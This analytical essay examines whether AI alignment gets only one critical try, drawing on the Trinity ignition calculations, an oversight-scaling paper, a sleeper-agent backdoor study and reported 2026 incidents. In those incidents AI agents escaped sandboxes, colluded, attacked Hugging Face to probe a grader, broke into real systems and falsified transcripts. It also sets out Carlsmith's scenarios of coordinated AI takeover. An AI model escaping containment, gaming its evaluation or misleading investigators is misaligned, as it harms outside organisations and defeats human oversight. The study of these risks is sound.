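### Learning something and learning enough

By 2026 Yudkowsky was complaining that people kept arguing against the claim that experiments with weaker AI are useless, which he had not made. Writing about the Mars Observer probe, he says that earlier learning did have an effect, "But humanity had not learned enough." He thinks the probe would have failed much sooner without that learning.

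His third example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built along its borders from 1929. The forts applied the lessons of the First World War and had air conditioning. France defended the Ardennes forest more lightly because its generals thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move troops there. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, reached the river beyond the forest in less than three days, and defeated France within six weeks.

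Yudkowsky imagines French officials protesting that a war is not a single try, because soldiers fight many small battles and the army can learn from each one. He calls this a fallacy of composition. A shoe company can try many shoe designs, but if it runs out of money, it doesn't get a second try at staying in business. In the same way, AI developers can make and correct thousands of mistakes and still have only one try at keeping control of a superintelligence.

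The Maginot Line is closer to the AI case than the probes are in one way, because the German army knew where the forts were and chose to go round them, while the Mars probes faced no adversary. It is also a less complete case of ruin than Yudkowsky suggests. Britain lost the same campaign, learned from it and went on fighting, and France was free again in 1944 because its allies had survived. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the defeat or fight on. The French could also have learned some of what they needed before the attack, since Yudkowsky mentions that the generals ignored war games suggesting that Germany could come through the Ardennes.

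### Christiano and Marks on trial and error

Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied to *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. (*Aligning* an AI system means getting it to pursue the aims its developers intend.) He agreed that alignment has to be right on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that researchers cannot learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejected.

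Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from ordinary research and development. They can reproduce the failures they fear on a small scale. They can also try to explain how a model reaches its answers, and can see that they have not yet succeeded. But nothing forces them to finish this work. If a company's bridge design is wrong, the bridge will collapse, but a company can go on building more powerful AI systems for years without solving alignment. Christiano concluded that this makes the problem much harder for institutions but has a smaller effect on the science.

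Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, commented at the time that talk of a first critical try understates how much people can learn from tries that are not critical. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, he again argued that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems beforehand can lower that chance considerably. This work includes alignment research, making the rest of society harder to attack, and having weaker AI systems do some of the research. In his view, how much it helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

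Marks expects this to repeat for a limited number of rounds, until there is a catastrophe or people can hand the problem to AI systems that will deal with it properly. If each of ten rounds had a 2% chance of catastrophe, the total would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If preparation cut the risk in each round to 0.2%, the total would fall to about 2%. Preparation could therefore greatly reduce the total risk even though every round was critical. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody can yet measure either of them.

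Marks thinks Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation could fail but rarely discusses the best reasons for expecting it to work. Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he thinks a mistake in the preparation would show up only when it was too late. Both could be right, since a method can reduce a risk substantially and still leave it unacceptably high.

### Carlsmith's distinctions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, separates several ideas that the phrase combines. A mistake can be irretrievable without being likely. Somebody drinking from a new bottle of water gets only one try at finding out whether it contains a deadly poison, but this is not a reason to worry. A small experiment near a supervolcano would likewise be a critical try if it had any chance of setting off an eruption, but the evidence might show that this was extremely unlikely.

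People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. Carlsmith explains that they do this by practising where less is at stake, in situations similar enough to teach them what they need. Before Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, robot craft had landed on the Moon, Apollo 8 had carried people around it, and the crew of Apollo 10 had flown the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface, which left only a very short part of the journey untested. A fire had also killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a test on the launch pad, and NASA had been able to stop and redesign the spacecraft.

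Carlsmith thinks the central worry is that AI developers cannot shorten the untested part in this way. He treats this as a separate claim that needs its own argument. People can still learn from failures they survive, for example by catching an AI system trying to take over.

### Four ways to reach a critical try

Carlsmith also asks what would make a try critical. He uses Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* to mean, roughly, that AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four types of this advantage.

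| Type | Who could take over | Example | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent without help from any other | An agent copies and improves itself so fast that nobody can stop it | Possible, and worth working for |
| Coordination | A group of agents that are able to act together | The agents that guard computer networks, supervise other AI systems and run weapons agree to seize power | Harder |
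| Short-term correlation | Agents that all seek power within a short time, without any agreement | A war weakens governments, and many agents separately take the opportunity | Harder still |
| Long-term correlation | Agents that all seek power over a longer period, without any agreement | One agent escapes and spreads in one country, another does so elsewhere six months later, and people fail to contain them | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to deal with each escape |

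The most important step in the argument is from one agent to a group. If only other powerful agents can stop agent A, a company might rely on agents B, C and D to do it. A then can't take over alone, but the four together may be strong enough to overpower everyone else, so safety depends on their not joining forces. Carlsmith suggests people could cut off the channels through which agents communicate, use tools that have no aims of their own, or build defences that humans can check. He doubts these measures would work with highly superintelligent agents that operate in ways people can't follow.

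Cutting communication between agents would not prevent correlated takeover attempts, because the agents do not need to talk to each other. If one agent visibly attempts a takeover, others may join in because of the confusion it has caused or because they expect a share of the result. Copies of one model would be especially likely to make the same choice, for the same reason they make poor back-ups for one another.

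The typology gives developers a way to address the first premise. If no single system is ever strong enough to overpower everyone else, one badly aligned model would cause a serious but recoverable accident. Yudkowsky replies that any plan for making AI systems hold each other in check also has to work the first time. He is right, but a plan that fails only if many separate systems turn on humanity may be less likely to fail than one that depends on a single system.

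### Rockets and steam engines

Yudkowsky had already used space travel to explain alignment in his 2018 dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. It is set in a world where people want to reach the Moon but have not discovered Newton's laws. One character warns that a rocket aimed at where the Moon appears in the sky will not end up there. She wants to start with the simpler problem of how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle the Earth without coming down. Her friend expects engineers to work out the steering once they have built the rocket.

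Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, replied in 2023 that neural networks are not much like rockets. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model usually does little damage, whereas swapping a rocket's fuel tank with one of its fins would destroy the rocket. Rockets also become harder to build as they get bigger, while larger language models usually perform better. These are good reasons not to assume that a small flaw in a model will be fatal. But Pope's examples mostly concern how well models perform tasks in familiar conditions. A model that answers questions correctly with two layers swapped might still behave badly when given a power it never had in training.

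In the 2026 discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, used NASA to defend Yudkowsky against Marks. NASA gets only one chance with each probe but depends heavily on trial and error beforehand, so he saw no conflict between having one chance and relying on trial and error. He took the phrase "first critical try" to mean that trial and error is insufficient, not that it is unimportant.

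A thought experiment about steam engines separates the kinds of knowledge that can carry over. Suppose that the first boiler above a certain size would destroy the world if it burst, but engineers could safely burst as many smaller ones as they liked. The stress in the wall of a long cylindrical boiler is roughly

*σ* = *p r*/*t*

where *p* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *t* the thickness of the wall. Engineers who knew only that half-inch plate had always held would use half-inch plate for the big boiler and kill everyone. Engineers who had worked out the formula from small boilers would know that one ten times as wide needs walls ten times as thick at the same pressure.

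The second group could still be wrong, because very thick steel can crack suddenly where a thin plate of the same steel would stretch. They would not have learned this from small boilers, so they would have to suspect it and test thick plates separately before building the big one. This is the kind of preparation that Christiano and Marks have in mind. It would probably work for boilers, because engineers could separately test each thing that changes with size.

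The history of steam engines gives some support to both sides. James Watt's improved engines were running in the 1770s, half a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of a theory of heat engines. Engineers made great progress without fully understanding what they were doing, but a great many boilers burst. Unlike AI systems, boilers raise no concern that they will behave safely while small in order to be scaled up. If an AI system could do this, small tests might be misleading even when engineers had allowed for every change in size.

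### What each side rejects and what could settle it

Several readers of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay objected that the dispute is now about quantity. They already agreed that there would be a first critical try and that people would learn something before it. They wanted to know how much would carry over, and the essay gave them no way to estimate it. One of Yudkowsky's defenders compared the situation to an artist who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question, and neither does telling her about another artist who was evicted. The stories of Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line are open to the same complaint, because we can't infer anything about the difference between two AI models from the difference between Earth orbit and deep space.

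Another reader cited forecasting research suggesting that almost nothing is wholly unique and that people can usually learn from similar cases, and thought that anyone who predicts a sudden break with past experience should have to argue for it. Yudkowsky argues for such a break on the grounds that NASA understood conditions in space far better than AI developers understand what happens inside their models, and that the change from a harmless system to one that can overpower humanity is larger than the change from a test chamber to space. He adds that an aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because science has no good theory of how such a virus would work. His argument supports caution, but it does not quantify how much past experience carries over.

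LeCun in effect rejects the first premise because he trusts developers not to build what they know to be unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it because they expect organisations to hand over control slowly. Evidence against these views would include a new model with dangerous abilities that its developers had not predicted, or a company letting a model make important decisions within weeks of its release. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent the first premise from coming true for a single AI agent, but probably not for groups of agents. Experiments could test this by having agents supervise one another, giving them a reason to collude, and measuring how often they do.

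Few people reject the second premise outright. Someone might do so by arguing that developers can fake an opportunity to take over so well that it no longer matters that it isn't real. They would have to show that capable models cannot tell it from a real one, and that stronger models would behave the same way.

Christiano and Marks accept the three numbered premises and reject the pessimistic fourth. The most direct evidence would come from developing a safety method on one generation of models, predicting how well it will work on the next, and publishing the result whether or not the prediction was right. A 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues shows one way such a method could fail. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which persisted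 most strongly in the largest models. The result shows that a model can behave well during safety training and still behave badly in conditions the training did not cover. It does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, because the researchers planted it on purpose.

A series of correct predictions would support Christiano and Marks, but, as with software projects, past successes alone would not make the next one nearly certain. Researchers would also have to explain why the method works and which changes in a model would stop it from working, as engineers can for a boiler using the formula for stress.

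## How the Trinity test's worst case was ruled out by calculation

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb also had to get their first try right, because they feared that the explosion might start a chain reaction that would consume the atmosphere. No ordinary explosive was hot enough to test the idea on a small scale, so they settled the question with theory before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

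Edward Teller had raised the danger as early as 1942, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). He worried about fusion, in which two light atomic nuclei join and release energy. Nuclei repel each other because they carry a positive charge, so they fuse readily only when extremely hot. If a bomb made the nitrogen in the air fuse, the energy released might heat the neighbouring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the world.

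### Energy gained and energy lost

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in LA-602, a 1946 Los Alamos report. They reasoned that the reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. They did not know several of the quantities they needed, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever there was doubt.

They thought collisions between two nitrogen nuclei were the most dangerous, because oxygen nuclei are more stable and yield little energy. Such a collision can produce a magnesium nucleus and an *alpha particle*, which is a helium nucleus, and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The authors assumed that every reaction released this much. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that two nuclei fuse whenever they touch. The energy gained per second for each nucleus is then

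*G* = ½ *N σ v* × 17.7 MeV

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, *σ* the target area that one nucleus presents to another, and *v* their average relative speed. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

Most of the energy loss comes from electrons. In air this hot, they have separated from their nuclei, and collisions with the nuclei heat them. An electron emits radiation whenever a nucleus deflects it, and this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The paper finds the temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it, and uses that temperature to calculate the loss.

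At lower temperatures the loss is thousands of times the gain. The ratio falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees. At that minimum, each nucleus gains about 1.3 MeV every millionth of a second and loses about 2.1 MeV. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls this ratio a "safety factor" and describes its low minimum as disquieting. The minimum is close to the 1.5 that engineers use for an airliner's structure, but the calculation already exaggerated the gain. Measurements published in 1976 suggest that *σ* is at most about half the assumed value, which would roughly double the ratio.

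No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature anyway. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so a smaller fireball would lose much of its energy to the cold air around it. A sphere of that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the nuclei have an average energy of 15 MeV each, so heating them alone takes about 6 × 10³² MeV. The Trinity bomb released the energy of 25,000 tons of TNT, or about 6 × 10²⁶ MeV, a million times too little. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would heat the air this way, so the real shortfall was about a hundred million times.

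They considered hydrogen in steam rising from the oceans, and a future hydrogen bomb, which would lose less of its energy as radiation. In a fireball much wider than 57 metres, the escaping radiation would take still more energy from the electrons. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. Because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

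### What the physicists knew in July 1945

Hackaday states that Teller and Konopinski published their findings about six months before the test, but LA-602 is dated August 1946, 13 months after it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes the report as a summary of the relevant calculations. This fits the recollection of Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview quoted on Physics Forums by the user undefined314, Bethe said that Teller had given the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos and that the resulting papers settled the question.

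The physicists therefore almost certainly did the decisive calculations before the test and wrote the full 1946 report afterwards. It is harder to say how much of the report's argument they already had at the time of the test, since Bethe was speaking 46 years later. One of them was still joking about the risk at the test site, offering colleagues a bet on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

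That story comes from *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself*, on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It also quotes Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton recalled telling J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, that the bombs "must never be made" without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. This put the burden of proof on the people building the bomb.

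Compton gave no number in this account. The number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him and published an article in 1959. Nautilus reports that, in her version, Compton would go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and that the scientists' estimate allegedly met this limit. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the calculated chance as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck's figure was probably three in a million, since Bethe used that figure when he denied her story in 1976. He wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.

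Bethe also said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. AI Impacts concludes that Compton probably did set a limit of three in a million, because he never disputed Buck's account. This is weak evidence, since he died in 1962 and may have had other reasons for not replying. LA-602 gives no probability of ignition, only a ratio of losses to gains and an estimate of the energy required. If Compton did set that limit, it was 300 times looser than the 1 in 100 million that Russell has suggested for extinction.

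### Castle Bravo and the lithium that was left out

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers, also from Los Alamos, had predicted an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but the explosion was equal to 15 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* cites press reports from that April that gave similar figures. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

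The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on neutrons to turn lithium-6 into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and expected almost nothing from lithium-7. But fast neutrons also split the lithium-7, producing a great deal of extra tritium. The designers knew the physics well, but they had left an important reaction out of their model.

An error of this size in the 1946 calculation could have wiped out the safety factor of 1.6. But LA-602 assumed that nitrogen would fuse as often as it possibly could, whereas the Bravo designers assumed that lithium-7 would hardly react. The Bravo designers wanted to predict the most likely yield, so they had less reason to assume the worst. The energy needed to heat the air was a separate obstacle that did not depend on the fusion rate, and even Bravo released only about 1/1,500 of that energy.

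### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe's "impossible" means impossible if the physics and the calculation are right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why that condition matters when the stakes are very high. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* if *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* if not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

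Scientists who calculate a risk usually report only *P*(*X* if *A*). Suppose they find a risk of one in a billion, but one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a flawed argument leaves a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

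Ord and colleagues defend the figure of one in 1,000 with evidence from other fields. One statistical model of medical journals suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. These figures make it hard to believe that physicists make mistakes in only one in a billion safety calculations, although neither figure measures that rate.

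A safety argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old relied on an incomplete theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an arithmetic error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

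Physicists have also made such a mistake when assessing a danger to the whole Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, they estimated that its chance of destroying the planet was below 2 in a billion per year, partly because the Earth had survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that this survival is poor evidence, since nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years on a flawed argument. The probability of disaster if the argument is sound, *P*(*X* if *A*), can be extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that a physicist put the probability of a disaster caused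 by black holes from the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure that is almost irrelevant beside the chance of a mistake.

Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as risky. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the one-in-a-billion figure should stand, the estimate would rise to about one in 10 million.

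Scientists can reduce the remaining risk by finding a second argument that would hold even if the first failed. The 1946 report partly does this. A mistake about how readily nitrogen fuses would not make the bomb any bigger, but both arguments depend on the same basic physics.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark later co-wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines the *Compton constant* as the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. It describes the Compton story as apocryphal and gives Compton's figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Buck's article.

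The paper is about *scalable oversight*, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. It treats this as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Both receive scores on the Elo scale used in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

where *H* is the Houdini's score at the game and *G* the Guard's. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins 1 time in 11. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game is flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with its general ability, and levels off once it plays perfectly. As a measure of general ability they use Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes for the better of two answers.

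They also consider oversight in several steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a Houdini scores 500 points below a Guard of equal general ability, each gains a point of skill for every point of general ability, and the target is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. A single 400-point step succeeds 64% of the time, two 200-point steps 72%, and four 100-point steps 68%. Four steps do worse than two because the added chances to fail outweigh the greater safety of each step.

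The researchers had language models play four games and used the results to estimate how well oversight would work across a 400-point gap in general ability if it used the best number of steps.

| Game | The Guard's task | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% | 86.5% |
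| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | 90.6% |

PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark found it 90% likely that a highly advanced AI would pose a threat. The paper's closest results to that figure are the failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames, and only the Wargames rate exceeds 90% at this gap. The estimated failure rates rise for stronger systems. But the paper does not present any of them as the Compton constant for superintelligence, and leaves that estimate to future work with more realistic tests.

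The games are a long way from that. In Wargames, another language model told the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. More capable models did not escape noticeably more often, so the 90.6% may depend more on how readily the narrator allows an escape than on the AI's ability. The narrator also had its own habits, such as making a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma the target of manipulation in 12% of the stories. In Debate, 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In Backdoor Code, a human would often have spotted the sabotage. More capable models were more likely to write sabotage that worked, but they did not hide it any better.

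The steps may not be independent either, since a supervisor corrupted without detection at one step could help the next model get past oversight. The researchers also told the models to misbehave, so the results estimate what happens if an AI tries to escape, not how likely it is to try. If one system in ten tried to escape and oversight failed 90% of the time, the chance of losing control would be 9%.

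Doubt about the argument also works differently here. It raises an estimate of one in a billion, but it usually lowers one of 90%. Someone who gives Tegmark's model a 20% chance of being right, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should arrive at

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

That is still far above any limit discussed for reactors or bombs. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using such rough numbers by comparing AI with the Space Shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support them when they warned against the fatal 1986 launch. It argues that when people have to choose, they may have nothing better than experts' imprecise judgements.

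Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had laws for radiation and electric repulsion that physicists had tested elsewhere, and a precise condition for disaster: the reaction would have to gain energy faster than it lost it. Where they lacked data, they could still put an upper limit on the danger, because nuclei cannot fuse more often than they collide, and their size limits how often they collide. Engels and colleagues have a line fitted to the scores of existing models. No known law makes that line continue to superintelligence, and nothing comparable to the size of a nucleus limits how good a Houdini can become. A capable AI might also change its behaviour in response to the precautions around it, which nitrogen does not do.

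The paper adds a formula for repeated attempts. If people need to keep control of a new system every *τ* years and fail each time with probability *p*, the time until they have an even chance of having lost control is

*t* = *τ* × ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 10% per attempt this is between six and seven attempts, and at Buck's three in a million it is about 231,000.

PC Gamer quotes Tegmark as saying that AI companies must calculate the constant themselves because "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method, this would create political pressure for safety rules. The companies cannot yet produce a number as trustworthy as the physicists' ratio. But if they published their calculations, outsiders could check whether each assumption overstates or understates the danger, as they can with the physicists' assumption that nitrogen nuclei always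 fuse when they touch.

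## What was learned from the AI agent break-ins of 2026

The AI accidents of 2026 did limited damage and left extensive records, so people could learn from them. An atomic bomb that set fire to the atmosphere would have left nobody to learn from it. The accidents are an early test of whether AI developers learn from failure as aviation does. To learn that way, somebody has to detect the failure, the company has to disclose it honestly, independent investigators must be free to look for the cause, and the fix has to work on the next system too.

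### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of *agents*, copies of a model that carry out long tasks using tools, and tried to keep each one isolated in a sandbox without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some reached the internet. Between 10 and 13 July around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. These agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took login credentials and some private data. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster.

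OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of this affected the company's products or its customers' data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, claims that the clean-up occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had soon worked out how to produce the answers. But the agents believed that an automated marker would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked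 Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marker worked. OpenAI's marker did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Yann LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes and said the agents had done what their operators asked, but the second claim is hard to defend. Each agent's instructions were to exploit one particular weakness in one particular program, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they knew Hugging Face was out of bounds. More than 90% of the 533 agents exchanging messages during the attack quickly joined it. Some refused, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that none alerted OpenAI.

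LeCun's claim that the incident was preventable has better support. OpenAI had run the test without the instructions and controls it gives paying customers. It later found that adding them could cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure in the same test by a factor of more than 100.

### What Anthropic and Google found

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about 1 in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left the connection open.

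Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had behaved best, but warned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

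In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but that explanation soon looked incomplete. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had been given internet access deliberately this time, so an accidentally open connection could not explain what happened. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

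*AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model also got out of a test environment and into real outside systems.

### How long detection and disclosure took

| Incident | Began | Developer recognised it | Developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet during training | May | One team noticed in late May, but those handling the July outage did not know | August |
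| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 10 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April (earliest case) | 24 July | 30 July |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the July attack. One came in May, when a team saw the messages. Another came on 27 June, when, according to California's complaint, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff attributed to normal test activity. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down an internal service. Engineers repaired it, closed the route they knew about and resumed testing, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The makers of the Comet had likewise fixed every cause they could think of before the second crash.

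Some employees had worried about security for much longer. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays a Reuters report in which five people said these concerns had reached executives and the board. They also said researchers often changed internal testing tools without a strict security review of each change.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In Anthropic's case, neither of the two victims the company had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out in a letter that the earliest case went undetected for about three months, and argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own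 systems would ever have found it.

Disclosure worked well in one case. Anthropic found its own incidents within three days of OpenAI's announcement, whereas United's warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA.

Bonta's complaint describes a worse record, alleging that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in internal tests and made only 27 of the cases public. It also alleges that agents entered databases where a foreign government kept health information. The records were probably Australian, since Inc. Russia lists Australian government websites among the systems named in the suit. Inc. Russia also reports that most of the incidents had not been publicised before. Cross had reported in October that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Notifying an organisation lets it repair its systems, but patients whose records it holds may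 not be told, and other AI developers cannot look for the same fault if they don't know about it.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying that the company has added safeguards and published technical reports, and that the suit singles it out for a risk the whole industry faces. Even if the count of 80 is right, a failure rate can't be calculated from it, because nobody has published how many runs it came from.

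The legal response could also make companies less open. According to Centrum.cz, the figure of 80 came from OpenAI's internal investigation. Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* reports that two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that had entered banks' networks. Pilots who report their mistakes have some protection from penalties, but an AI company that carefully counts its own failures may be collecting evidence for a prosecutor. States have good reason to punish negligence, but if they do, they also need another way to learn about near misses.

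### What the outside investigators could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigated without payment and spent six days at OpenAI rather than the two originally planned. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered their questions. Wijk and colleagues think this sets an excellent precedent.

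The investigators had much less freedom than the NTSB, which doesn't need an airline's permission to ask a question. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had proposed. They examined almost nothing from before 7 July and nothing from after 13 July, which left out the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the investigation, and it removed some details of how that model had been trained.

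The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were any good. OpenAI addressed the first question itself. It found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. This may be the most useful finding for developers of the next model because it identifies a cause they can change, but no outsider has checked it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted beforehand that METR's review would not be a full search for root causes, and METR had said so explicitly.

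Wijk and colleagues also had to consider whether AI agents were misleading them, a problem crash investigators don't have with a flight recorder. The transcripts were so long that they needed AI agents to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and they warn that they cannot rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that agents had inserted, apparently as small experiments.

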